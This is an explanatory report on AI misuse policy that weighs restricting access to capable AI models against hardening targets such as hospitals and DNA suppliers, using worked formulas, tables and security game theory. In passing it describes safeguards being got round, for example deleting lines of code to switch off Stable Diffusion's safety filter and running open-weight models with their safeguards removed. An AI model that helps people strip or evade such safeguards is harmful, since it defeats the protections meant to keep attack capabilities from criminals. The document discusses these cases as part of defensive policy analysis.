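# Hardening targets and restricting access to AI: when one can replace the other

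## Access restrictions, hardening, and what it means for one to replace the other

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to break into a computer network or design a toxin. Governments and AI companies try to reduce it in two broad ways. Access restrictions limit who can obtain or use a dangerous AI capability, through developer licences, export controls on chips, customer vetting and filters on what a model will answer. Hardening makes attacks fail or do less damage whatever tools the attacker has, and it includes patching software, screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early. Many proposals combine the two without settling how one affects the other. Perhaps a society that has hardened its hospitals, power grids and laboratories can safely relax the restrictions, or perhaps doing so would lose part of the benefit of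 its defences.

### One attack from start to finish

Suppose a gang wants to extort a hospital by encrypting its patient records. Nobody in the gang can write an exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to break in), so they look for an AI model that can. Access restrictions may stop them at this point. The developer may offer the capable version only to security firms whose identity and work it has checked, which is called gated access. Filters on the public version may block requests for attack code. A licensing law might require the developer to satisfy a regulator before releasing the model. Compute controls, which limit who can buy or rent the specialised chips that large models need, make it hard for the gang to train its own model.

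Suppose the gang gets a model anyway, because someone finds a way around the filters or a company elsewhere publishes an open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so its developer cannot withdraw it. The gang now has uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using the AI. A crew that already had a skilled hacker would gain less. The gang still needs a way into the hospital. The model finds a flaw in the remote-login software, but the hospital's technicians installed the patch last month. The gang then gets a password through forged emails, but can't log in without the second code the hospital requires. On the fourth day, a tired clerk reads that code out over the telephone, and the gang gets in.

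How bad things get from here depends on whether the hospital had, long before, split its network into segments, so that intruders in the billing office cannot reach the wards, and kept offline backups from which it can rebuild its records without paying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with more than 100 contributors, lists these defences among its examples of how to build resilience to AI-enabled cyberattacks.

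*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path into five general steps. Somebody develops a capability, it diffuses to various users, one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows (here the break-in), and that harm has a further impact, which can be measured in lives, money or damage to national security. Measures that act on the first two steps, by changing which capabilities exist or who gets them, are "capability-modifying". Measures that act on the later steps are adaptation, which reduces the expected damage while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Adaptation can work by avoidance (making the harmful use difficult or costly), by defence (making it less likely that the use ends in harm) or by remedy (limiting what follows once harm has occurred). The paper compares this with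 climate policy, where some measures cut emissions and others prepare for the warming that happens regardless.

Access restrictions and hardening divide at the same place. A biological attack runs along the same five steps, though the measures look quite different.

| Step | Cyberattack on a hospital | Release of a pathogen | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Licences for large training runs | Training data without hazardous virology | Access restriction |
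| Diffusion | Gated access; filters on attack code | Filters on questions about making pathogens | Access restriction |
| Use | Keeping staff contact details out of public view | Screening of DNA synthesis orders | Hardening |
| Initial harm | Patches; a second code at login | Protective equipment | Hardening |
| Impact | Segmented networks; offline backups | Early detection, contact tracing, stockpiled medicines | Hardening |

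Many writers say "resilience" where this table says "hardening". Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt, while Bengio and colleagues use it to mean the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Both definitions describe a property of a society, and hardening is the concrete steps people take to acquire it.

### Where the line falls in doubtful cases

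Model safeguards, the refusals and filters that a developer builds into a model or wraps around it, count as access restrictions, though they resemble hardening in making some attempted attacks fail. A user whose every request for exploit code is blocked does not have the capability that matters, even with an account. The safeguards also do nothing about an attacker who uses another model, whereas a hospital's patch works whichever model the attacker uses. Current practice treats safeguards and gated access as one mechanism. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes generally available models whose safeguards block most cybersecurity work and a three-tier programme that gives vetted professionals looser filters. Anthropic's reason is that cybersecurity skills are dual-use, since finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix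 it or exploit it.

An access restriction is more stringent the smaller the share of would-be attackers it lets through. Safeguards on open-weight models tend not to be very stringent. For example, users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code (Anderljung and Hazell 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*).

DNA synthesis screening is harder to classify. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a company that screens orders compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. This restricts access to DNA, but researchers have classed such controls both as access restrictions and as hardening. Anderljung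 and Hazell count controls on the physical ingredients of an attack as capability restrictions, alongside controls on models, because the attacker needs both. A year later, Bernardi and colleagues, including Anderljung, put limits on an attacker's key resources under adaptation. Bengio and colleagues specifically list DNA screening as a resilience measure.

DNA synthesis screening counts as hardening here because it withholds DNA, and a good screener catches an order for smallpox genes whether the customer used an AI model or a published paper. Hardening biology in order to loosen restrictions on AI therefore partly means moving a restriction from software to a physical supply chain, where it can also be evaded. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, by ChinaTalk's figure, and a customer whom one supplier turns away can try a laxer one. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid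 synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces how screening in the United States went from voluntary industry practice to executive and legislative action. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the new federal policy applies to federally funded science, and that Congress would have to extend it to other buyers.

A single programme sometimes includes both access restrictions and hardening. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how CERT Polska, a Polish cyber response team, used the company's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik network devices, which the manufacturer then fixed. Limiting who may use such a model is an access restriction. Fixing the vulnerabilities is hardening, and it protects MikroTik's customers even if the access restriction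 fails. Criminal penalties don't fit well into either category. Bernardi and colleagues class them as avoidance, since the threat of punishment deters use, but they neither block access to a model nor make potential targets harder to attack.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two measures substitutes when more of one lowers the benefit of adding more of the other, and complements when more of one raises it. Benefit here means harm prevented, before subtracting costs.

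A family with a small child and a garden pool can put up a fence and pay for swimming lessons. The better the fence, the less often the child ends up in the water and the less often the lessons save her life, so the fence and the lessons are substitutes. The family could also put an alarm on the fence. A fence that takes a toddler two minutes to climb is far more useful if an alarm brings a parent running in that time, and the alarm is far more useful if the fence delays the child, so these two are complements. Whether a fence is a substitute for another safety measure or a complement to it therefore depends on the measure.

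Calling two measures substitutes is also a weaker claim than saying that one can replace the other. Swimming lessons keep some value if a child can climb the pool fence. One measure replaces another when there is so much of it that more of the other is no longer worth having. This has not happened in road safety. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites the fall in road deaths from around 1970, while the number of vehicles kept rising, as a success for adaptation through seatbelts, crumple zones, airbags and speed limits, but drivers still need a licence.

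Anderljung and Hazell describe both relations in AI. They recommend considering restrictions more seriously where later measures work badly, which treats the two as substitutes. They give the example of nuclear weapons, which are so hard to defend against that states try to limit who has them. They apply the same reasoning to a 2021 experiment in which two researchers reversed the toxicity setting of a drug-discovery program and, after a few hours on a 2015 laptop, had a list of more than 40,000 toxins. Because the harm from a chemical attack is hard to limit, they favour restrictions on such programs, although they think screening by chemical suppliers probably matters more. They also describe complements. If the owner of an image generator puts invisible watermarks in its output, social media platforms can find and label fakes they would otherwise miss, but the watermarks achieve little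 unless platforms look for them.

Restricting access can also complement hardening by giving defenders time. A restriction's catch-up time is how long attackers take to obtain an equivalent capability by another route. During that time, defenders may have a head start, a period in which they have the capability, or at least warning of it, and attackers do not. If defenders use the head start to patch, the restriction makes their patches more valuable because they are in place before the attack. Otherwise, the restriction only delays the harm.

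### Three questions in one

Arguments about whether hardening can replace restrictions often mix up three questions. One is the technical question of whether more of either lowers the benefit of the other. The answer depends on facts about attackers and targets, including how attackers react to defences. A gang that finds a hospital well patched may attack a nearby school instead. Security researchers call this shift from a protected target or method to a less protected one transference. Because of it, a defence that protects the hospital very well may prevent much less harm across the town, and so do less to make restrictions unnecessary.

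How strict a restriction should be, given the state of defences, also depends on how much it hinders legitimate use. Nearly every restriction on misuse does so, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They break it into two ratios. The value ratio compares the number of misuses times their average harm with the number of legitimate uses times their average value. The targetedness ratio measures how precisely a restriction hits misuse and spares legitimate use. In this framework, hardening would lower the value ratio. Patching a hospital's systems, for example, makes the average misuse less harmful, so a restriction that was justified may no longer be. A more precise filter would improve targetedness and strengthen the case for the restriction. Two people can therefore agree on the technical question and still disagree about what to do, because one of them thinks the restriction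 does little harm to legitimate use.

Access restrictions can hinder defenders. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some security researchers complain that limits on the defender tier of OpenAI's access programme leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Defences also change at their own pace, so a restriction with a catch-up time of six months cannot cover for a defence that takes five years to build, however strict the restriction is at first.

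Politically, support for one kind of measure may draw support away from the other. People who feel better protected may become less cautious or less willing to back further safeguards, which psychologists and economists call risk compensation. Ministers also have limited money and attention, and a government that has just announced a licensing regime for AI may find it easy to cut spending on hospital IT. But alarm about AI could also raise support for both kinds of measure.

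Hardening and access restrictions might complement each other in their effects yet compete for the same budget. A company that shows patching has made its model less useful to criminals has answered the technical question, but it still needs to show that its access restrictions are burdensome enough to justify removing them. A campaigner may fear that money for hardening will weaken the case for a ban, but that political concern is no reason to doubt that hardening works.

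### The positions, and what turns on the answer

Four positions recur in the debate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for lasting nonproliferation, in which states use chip controls, information security and model safeguards to keep catastrophic capabilities from rogue actors. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, wants to use restriction to gain time. She calls the gap before a capability spreads an adaptation buffer and would use it to build defences. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lean towards resilience instead of restriction because they consider a defence with a single chokepoint brittle. Bernardi and colleagues take the fourth position, which is to pursue restriction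 and resilience together. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also recommends this, because other forms of governance may prove inadequate or take a long time to mature.

These positions overlap more than their labels suggest. Toner favours some delay in open releases, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They disagree mainly about how long a restriction should last and what would justify lifting it. Both questions depend on how restrictions and hardening interact.

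A regulator who thinks hardening can substitute for access restrictions will plan to loosen licensing as hospitals and utilities improve their security. If the two are in fact complements, loosening licensing also wastes part of what the hospitals spent. A regulator who mistakes substitutes for complements will keep useful tools from researchers and defenders for years after the restrictions stop being needed. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights risks more by publishing too early than by waiting, because publication cannot be reversed.

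Direct evidence on whether hardening can replace access restrictions is scarce. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on whether most resilience measures work against AI-enabled harm, and how those measures combine with restrictions is a further question. The available evidence includes formal models, trials and tests, the record of models that companies released in 2026, cost-benefit studies and historical cases from older fields such as aviation and nuclear security, surveys, and documents from the parties themselves. These are best considered separately, because a survey can help answer the political question but hardly the technical one, and the reverse is true of a formal model. Formal models come first because they define "lowers the benefit" exactly.

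## The arithmetic of two barriers in a row

The gang in the hospital example had to get past two barriers, the access restriction and then the hospital's hardening. We can calculate how far a gain at one barrier makes up for a loss at the other with a six-variable formula. The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that hardening works equally well against attackers with and without AI, and that the two barriers fail for unrelated reasons.

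### Building the formula

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year (N) to break into a country's hospitals, and each success costs $2 million (L). Without AI, 1% of attempts succeed (v0), causing ten break-ins and $20 million in losses. With an AI model, 5% succeed (v1), so if every attacker had it, there would be fifty break-ins and $100 million in losses. The uplift is the gap between v0 and v1, here four percentage points.

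An access restriction lets only some attackers reach the model. If a is the share who reach it, v0 is the success rate without the model and v1 is the rate with it, the average success rate is v0 + a(v1 − v0). If v0 is 1%, v1 is 5% and a quarter of attackers reach the model, the average is 1% plus a quarter of four points, or 2%.

Hardening comes next. Let h be the share of otherwise successful attacks that still succeed once the hospitals have improved their defences. At h = 1 the defences are as they are today, and at h = 0.5 half of the break-ins that would work today fail. Multiplying everything together gives:

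*expected harm = N × L × h × [v0 + a(v1 − v0)]*

Some hardening, such as offline backups, reduces the damage from a break-in but not its likelihood. Halving L has the same effect on expected harm as halving h, so h can represent both kinds of hardening. Expected harm is an average over many years, and a single year could be far better or worse. All the figures here are invented.

### How much access hardening allows

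Suppose the government will tolerate a success rate of 1%, the country's rate before AI. For each level of hardening, the largest share of attackers who can have the model without exceeding that limit is the tolerated rate divided by h, minus v0, all divided by the uplift.

| Share of attacks that hardening lets through (h) | Tolerable access if v1 is 5% | Tolerable access if v1 is 10% |
|---|---|---|
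| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

If access is plotted against h, the first four figures in the middle column lie on a curve of equal risk, where every point has the same expected harm. The curve gets steeper as hardening improves. Cutting h from 1 to 0.5 lets only a quarter of attackers have the model without raising expected harm, while the small step from 0.25 to 0.2 lets another quarter have it. A government that hardens its hospitals only a little can therefore relax its restrictions only a little without increasing the risk.

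The right-hand column shows that access restrictions relaxed for one model can become necessary again for a better one. At h = 0.2, a 5% model needs no access restriction, but when a better model raises v1 to 10%, tolerable access falls to 44%. A rule that lets anyone use the best available model would then have to be withdrawn, or hardening would have to double.

The 44% figure is too high if the older model has already been released with open weights, because the calculation assumes that people without the new model have no AI at all. If they all have the old model, their success rate is 5%, which at h = 0.2 already uses up the whole 1% allowance. The earlier release has then removed the safety margin that hardening created, so no access to the new model is tolerable until the hospitals improve again.

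### Smaller benefits, equal proportions

If every attacker has the model, hardening that halves successful attacks lowers the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, from 5% to 2.5%. If a quarter have it, the same hardening lowers the rate by one point, and if nobody has it, by half a point. Restrictions also become less valuable as hardening improves. Keeping the model from every attacker lowers the success rate by four points with no hardening (h = 1), but by only 0.8 points when hardening stops 80% of otherwise successful attacks (h = 0.2). The two measures are substitutes because each reduces the benefit of the other, and this effect grows with the uplift.

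In proportional terms, neither measure gets weaker. Halving h always halves the harm, and a complete restriction always removes 80% of it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg found the same pattern in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, which models extinction risk by multiplying the probabilities that a catastrophe starts, that it then becomes global, and that it then kills everyone. Halving any of the three halves the risk, but a cut of 0.1 in one reduces the risk more when the other two are large. Restrictions can therefore still remove 80% of the harm while preventing only a fifth as many break-ins as before. The number of break-ins prevented is the relevant figure for deciding what to spend, because that is what the budget buys.

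Lowering h can bring the harm towards zero, but restricting AI can't bring it below what attackers achieve without AI. If the government wanted a success rate of 0.5% in this example, even a perfect restriction would leave the rate at 1%, and the hospitals would have to halve it themselves.

### What the cheapest mix depends on

Every point on the curve is equally safe, so cost decides between them. Restrictions cost society the legitimate work that people can't do without the model, and hardening costs staff time and equipment. Both usually get dearer as they go. The first users a developer turns away are people nobody would vouch for, and the last are the hospitals' own security staff. The first patches are routine, while later improvements mean replacing old machines. Suppose the annual costs, in millions of dollars, look like this:

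| h | Share of attackers with access | Restriction | Hardening | Total | Total if a sharper filter halves the cost of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 22 | 8 | 30 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 3 | 20 | 23 | 21.5 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With the first set of costs, strong hardening with a light restriction is the cheapest of the four options. A filter that better distinguishes attackers from honest users moves the cheapest point back towards restriction, even though the attackers and hospitals are the same. This is a numerical example of the effect of better targeting that Anderljung and Hazell describe.

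A mixture is cheapest here because each further step on either barrier costs more than the last. If blocking each further user cost the same and each halving of h cost the same, one of the two extremes would always be cheapest. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also rely on rising costs when they advise splitting a large budget across all three of their layers. A small budget may run out while the best layer is still the best buy. They warn against spending on a layer that is nearly certain to fail. If a large asteroid causes a catastrophe at all, it will very probably be a global one, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food, and not on keeping the catastrophe from becoming global.

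A drawback of a fixed tolerance is that society uses every gain from hardening to loosen access and none to improve safety. Weighing costs against harm can give a different answer. At h = 1, a complete restriction prevents 40 break-ins a year, worth $80 million, for a cost of $40 million. At h = 0.2, it prevents only eight, worth $16 million, which is less than it costs, so hardening has replaced it. But a light restriction that stops a quarter of attackers, which the tolerance rule would have scrapped, still prevents two break-ins at h = 0.2, worth $4 million, for a cost of $3 million.

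### When hardening only stops attackers without AI

The calculations so far assume that hardening works equally well against every attacker. Suppose instead that hospitals train their staff to spot forged emails by clumsy spelling and odd phrasing. The training halves the success rate of attackers who write their own emails but has no effect on emails written by a model. If every attacker has the model, the training has no benefit. If only 20% have it, the training works against the other 80% and lowers the overall success rate from 1.8% to 1.4%. Tightening the restriction makes the training more useful, so here the two are complements. A regulator who relaxed the restriction because staff had been trained would reduce the benefit of the training.

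Hardening and restriction are substitutes if hardening reduces the chance of success by more percentage points for an attacker with the model than for one without it. If the reduction is larger for the attacker without the model, they are complements.

The test favours substitutes because an attacker with the model starts with a higher chance of success, which gives hardening more to remove. Hardening that stops half of unassisted attacks cuts a 1% chance of success by half a point. To cut a 5% chance by half a point, it needs to stop only a tenth of assisted attacks. Hardening can therefore be five times less effective against AI and still reach the break-even point. Hardening and restricting access are complements of this sort only when AI defeats the defence almost completely. That is probably true of some defences, such as checking emails for spelling mistakes, but probably not of a second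 code at login or a backup on a disconnected disk.

### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying h by the rest of the formula assumes that an attacker's chance of getting the model is independent of his chance of beating the hospital's defences. That is doubtful, since skill helps with both. In one row of the table, a quarter of attackers have the model and hardening lets through half of attacks. Those averages would still hold if the quarter with the model were the skilled attackers, and hardening did nothing against them but stopped two thirds of attacks by everyone else. The success rate, however, would be 1.5% instead of the tolerated 1%.

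Barriers can also fail together because one event breaks both. Suppose each of two barriers fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. Now suppose half of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that occurs 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, each barrier fails independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total at 10%. Both fail independently in only about 0.3% of all cases, so the joint failure rate is about 5.3%, about five times the rate without a shared cause. Eliminating every separate fault in both barriers would only lower the joint rate to 5%.

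An access restriction and a hospital's defences could fail together if, for example, the developer's misuse filter and the hospital's security scanner run on the same AI model. An attack technique that the model doesn't recognise could then get past the filter as a request and past the scanner as an intrusion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems with the same training will tend to miss the same things when they write, defend and test software. It cites work in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others with a similar structure.

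Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, measured how large such an effect can be. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. Those programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to AI coding agents, kept the 48 programs that passed a first screening, and ran each on a million random test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

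Redundancy still helped Ron and colleagues, who cut average failures by about two thirds, from 387 per million to 131, when they grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote. If the failures had been independent, the average would have been less than one per million. The experiment concerned programming errors under random testing, with no attacker looking for the weak inputs, so it doesn't show how often a misuse filter and a hospital's defences would fail together. But it does suggest that building systems separately is poor evidence that they will fail independently.

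Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them and tentatively concluded that the cheap and widely used ones share almost all their weaknesses. They therefore advise researchers to favour techniques that fail in different conditions, often even over more reliable ones. In the two-barrier example, a second barrier that fails 40% of the time for unrelated reasons gives a joint failure rate of 4%, lower than the 5.3% from the more reliable barrier that shares a cause of failure with the first.

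A developer's customer checks and a hospital's offline backups have different staff and suppliers, while two filters at one company may share almost everything. This gives some reason to combine restrictions with hardening instead of adding more of either.

### Swiss cheese and its critics

Safety specialists usually picture layered defence as slices of Swiss cheese, an image from James Reason that *Patient safety in dentistry* dates to 1990. Each slice is a barrier, the holes are its weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The image is so common that Ronald Westrum, a safety expert quoted in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, remembered six speakers in a row showing the diagram at one conference.

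The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, recommends several independent, overlapping layers of protection for AI and compares them to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. It adds that such methods are unlikely to be enough on their own because they focus on preventing accidents and malfunctions.

The caution matters a great deal for misuse. The holes in Reason's picture open and close at random, but a gang acts deliberately and doesn't wait for them to line up. If two barriers together let through 1% of attempts, a gang that makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting in at least once. A gang that learns from each failure should do better, and the formula also leaves out gangs that move on to a softer target.

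Other critics object to how the picture shapes people's thinking. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* credits it with getting investigators to look past the last person's mistake to the earlier faults behind it, but finds problems in both the metaphor and the drawing. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* places the model among those that treat an accident as a chain of events, and warns that a model's assumptions shape the results of any analysis that uses it. The same warning applies to the formula here, which assumes that the two barriers stand in a row and are independent. The simple trade between access and hardening follows from those assumptions.

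### Preventing a loss or shrinking it

The economics paper *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes two ways to deal with a risk besides buying insurance. Self-protection makes a loss less likely, as a burglar alarm does, and self-insurance makes the loss smaller, as keeping jewellery in a bank does. *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) still uses these definitions. In the hospital example, restrictions on the model and patches are self-protection, and offline backups are self-insurance.

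Ehrlich and Becker's best-known result is that bought insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, while bought insurance and self-protection could be complements (summarised in Courbage, 2001, *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*). Bought insurance and self-insurance both reduce the loss from the same bad outcome, so more of one reduces the need for the other. Self-protection, however, can lower the price of insurance. If the insurer charges less to people with alarms, a family with a large policy saves more by fitting one than a family with a small policy does.

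Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in a passage from *The Problem of the Uninsured* quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, say that self-protection may be a substitute for bought insurance or a complement to it, depending on whether insurers monitor it and reward it with lower premiums. They think insurers are unlikely to do this for typical health insurance. They add that sufficiently effective self-protection or self-insurance makes people more likely to go without bought insurance altogether, which is an insurance example of one measure replacing another.

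If restrictions are relaxed as hospitals harden, the hospitals pay for the hardening while the developer and its customers gain from the looser access. A hospital therefore has little reason to do more, and may even face more attackers than before. Battiston and Menegatti (2023), in *Interaction in prevention*, study this kind of problem in general. When people's prevention efforts affect one another, each person acting separately may do more or less than would be best for everyone. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* applies Ehrlich and Becker's distinction to national security and also finds that governments tend to misallocate their effort.

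Expected harm is also a limited measure because it treats a hundred break-ins at $2 million each the same as a single $200 million disaster, although most people would fear the disaster more. Greater fear doesn't necessarily lead to more spending on prevention. Money spent on making a loss less likely is gone if the loss happens anyway, which makes the worst case slightly worse, so a more cautious person may buy less self-protection. Backups that work reliably don't have this problem, because they reduce the loss in exactly the case people fear.

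### Where the numbers would come from

The figures used in the formula have to be estimated separately, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a way to do this. Analysts first estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. They then ask experts how much a given result, such as a model's benchmark score, should change each part of the estimate. Finally, they draw many random values from the experts' ranges to get a distribution for the total risk. The output is only as reliable as the experts' judgement, but it does show how much they disagree.

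*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports tentative results for nine types of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The increase came from all four factors in the models: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. But the formula above attributes the whole effect of AI to the chance of success. If attackers with the model also make twice as many attempts, the harm is the same as if v1 had doubled, so the right-hand column of the first table applies even though each attempt still succeeds 5% of the time. At h = 0.2, tolerable access would then be 44% instead of 100%.

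Even a rough estimate of the total risk would not show whether hardening and restrictions are substitutes. To find that out, someone has to test attackers with and without the model against the same defence and compare how many successful attacks the defence prevents in each group.

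## Models in which attackers respond to defences

The formula for two barriers leaves out transference, in which attackers shift to less protected targets. Game theorists have studied this mostly in relation to terrorism.

In these models, the defender usually divides a budget among the possible targets first. The attacker then sees the result and strikes where the expected gain (the target's value times the chance of success) is highest. Attackers therefore don't always choose the least protected target, since an unlocked garden shed is easy to rob but rarely worth the trouble. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006) that the US Department of Homeland Security did not treat terrorists as fully strategic when it managed risk, and that this could misdirect a lot of money.

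### Three sites and one attacker

*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses four settings. In the baseline setting, the sites are independent, so money spent protecting one does not affect the protection of any other. The sites are still linked because the attacker compares them.

Suppose a government guards three sites, which it and the attacker both value at 100, 60 and 40 (these numbers are invented). The attacker can strike only once, and an attack on an unprotected site always succeeds. Each unit of budget spent on a site lowers the success rate of an attack there by ten percentage points. With no protection, the attacker hits the site worth 100 and the loss is 100.

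Four units spent on the first site lower the attacker's expected gain there to 60, the same as at the second site. A fifth unit there doesn't reduce the expected loss, because the attacker goes to the second site instead. To reduce the loss further, the government has to harden both sites. Bringing both down to 40 takes six units at the first site and three and a third at the second, or about 9.3 in total. The third site needs no protection until then. Six units at the first site would cut the expected loss from 100 to 40 if the attacker would attack only that site, but they cut it only to 60 if the attacker can choose another.

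In Powell's second setting, the defender can also spend on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect all the sites if they succeed. Suppose one unit of this general spending stops 5% of the remaining attacks, whatever their target.

| Attacker's best expected gain | Spent on hardening so far | Sites to harden next | Loss prevented by one more unit of hardening | Loss prevented by one unit of the general measure |
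|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | First | 10 | 5 |
| 60 | 4 | First and second | 3.75 | 3 |
| 40 | 9.3 | All three | 1.94 | 2 |

Hardening is the better use of the budget until the attacker's best gain falls to 40. From there the government must spread each unit of hardening over three sites, and the general measure becomes slightly better. If every further unit of hardening still removed ten points, however, three more units would bring the loss to 34.2, against 34.3 for three units of the general measure. But hardening rarely stays that effective. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), which summarises Bier's work with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, assumes that each extra unit achieves less than the last and that no finite budget makes a site perfectly safe. On those assumptions the general measure would probably remain better.

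The two measures are substitutes, since the general measure prevents 5 without hardening and only 2 with it. But as more sites need protection, it takes more hardening to replace the general measure. At the start, half a unit of hardening makes up for a lost unit of the general measure. It takes 0.8 of a unit when two sites need protection, and slightly more than one when all three do. Once a government has hardened its most attractive targets, further hardening will therefore be a poorer replacement for a border, or for anything that works like one.

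### Where a restriction on AI resembles a border

An access restriction can protect many targets at once, because a gang without a capable model is less dangerous to every hospital, school and power company. Researchers call such measures overarching protection. *Individual versus overarching protection and attack of assets* (Hausken, 2014) gives border security, counterintelligence and public health measures as examples. In Hausken's model, an attacker has to breach the shared layer and then the target's own. Under assumptions he considers reasonable, the defender prefers to have both layers and the attacker prefers to face only one.

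Hardening, as the term is used here, includes public health measures and patches that a software maker sends to all its customers. The three-site example therefore supports shared protection in general. It favours access restrictions only if they cost less, or stop more, than a patch or a disease-monitoring network that also covers everyone.

Access restrictions differ from a border in two other ways. In *Individual versus overarching protection against strategic attacks* (Levitin and Hausken, 2012), as in Hausken's model, an attacker who can't get through the shared layer can't attack at all, whereas an AI restriction removes only the uplift the gang gets from AI. A restriction that applies to only one developer is also closer to a lock on one site than to a border, because the gang can turn to another company's model.

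*Special versus General Protection and Attack of Two Assets* (Hausken, 2019) finds that a player combines protection of one asset with general protection of both when protecting that asset costs less per unit than protecting the other or protecting both together. A government applying this result would pay for hardening where it is cheap, perhaps in hospitals that already have competent technicians, and rely on shared measures for the rest.

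### Natural outbreaks and unknown motives

Powell's third setting covers threats that are partly strategic and partly natural. His example is public health, which deals with both bioterrorism and new diseases. Suppose the government in the three-site example has spent its first four units, and that natural outbreaks at the third site would cause an expected loss of 40. A unit of protection that cuts this loss by a tenth saves 4, more than either option against the attacker, although no attacker would yet choose that site. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) covers both kinds of threat and lets the attacker choose how much effort to make. *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) compares hardening with shared protection against both intentional and natural threats.

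AI restrictions do nothing about natural outbreaks, so hardening against disease would still be partly justified even if restrictions worked perfectly. A country that has paid for early detection because of influenza also gets some protection against misuse without further spending, so restricting biological AI tools would add less. The same applies, less strongly, to cyber defence, since offline backups help with accidental failures as well as attacks.

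In the fourth setting, the defender is unsure which targets the attacker prefers. Bier's model has the same assumption, and one of its results is that making a site too secure can increase the expected loss. Suppose a successful attack on a government ministry would cause a loss of 100 and one on a monument a loss of 20, but the attacker wants publicity and values them equally. If attacks on the ministry succeed half the time and attacks on the monument succeed 60% of the time, the attacker chooses the monument and the expected loss is 12. If the government then lowers the success rate at the monument to 10%, the attacker switches to the ministry and the expected loss rises to 50.

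Bier concludes that it can be best to leave a less valuable site undefended, and criticises a US formula that guaranteed every state 0.75% of certain preparedness grants. She adds that occasional small attacks could even be a sign that a defensive strategy is working. An AI-equipped gang that can no longer get into dental practices might turn to a hospital, so the number of hardened organisations is a poor measure of how much harm remains.

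Bier finds that a defender can reduce the chance of a successful attack at reasonable cost only if the number of valuable targets is limited. If ten sites were each worth 100, instead of only one, a unit of hardening spread over them would lower the attacker's best gain by only 1, while the general measure would still prevent 5. This is a serious difficulty for replacing restrictions by hardening one organisation at a time, since a country has a great many organisations worth attacking.

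### What attackers can see

In Bier's model, the defender does better by announcing its defences than by hiding them. Bhan and Kabiraj (2018), in *Countering Terror Cells*, reach the opposite conclusion. They say the results differ because Bier's attacker may have something better to do than attack, while their terrorist cell is already committed to an operation.

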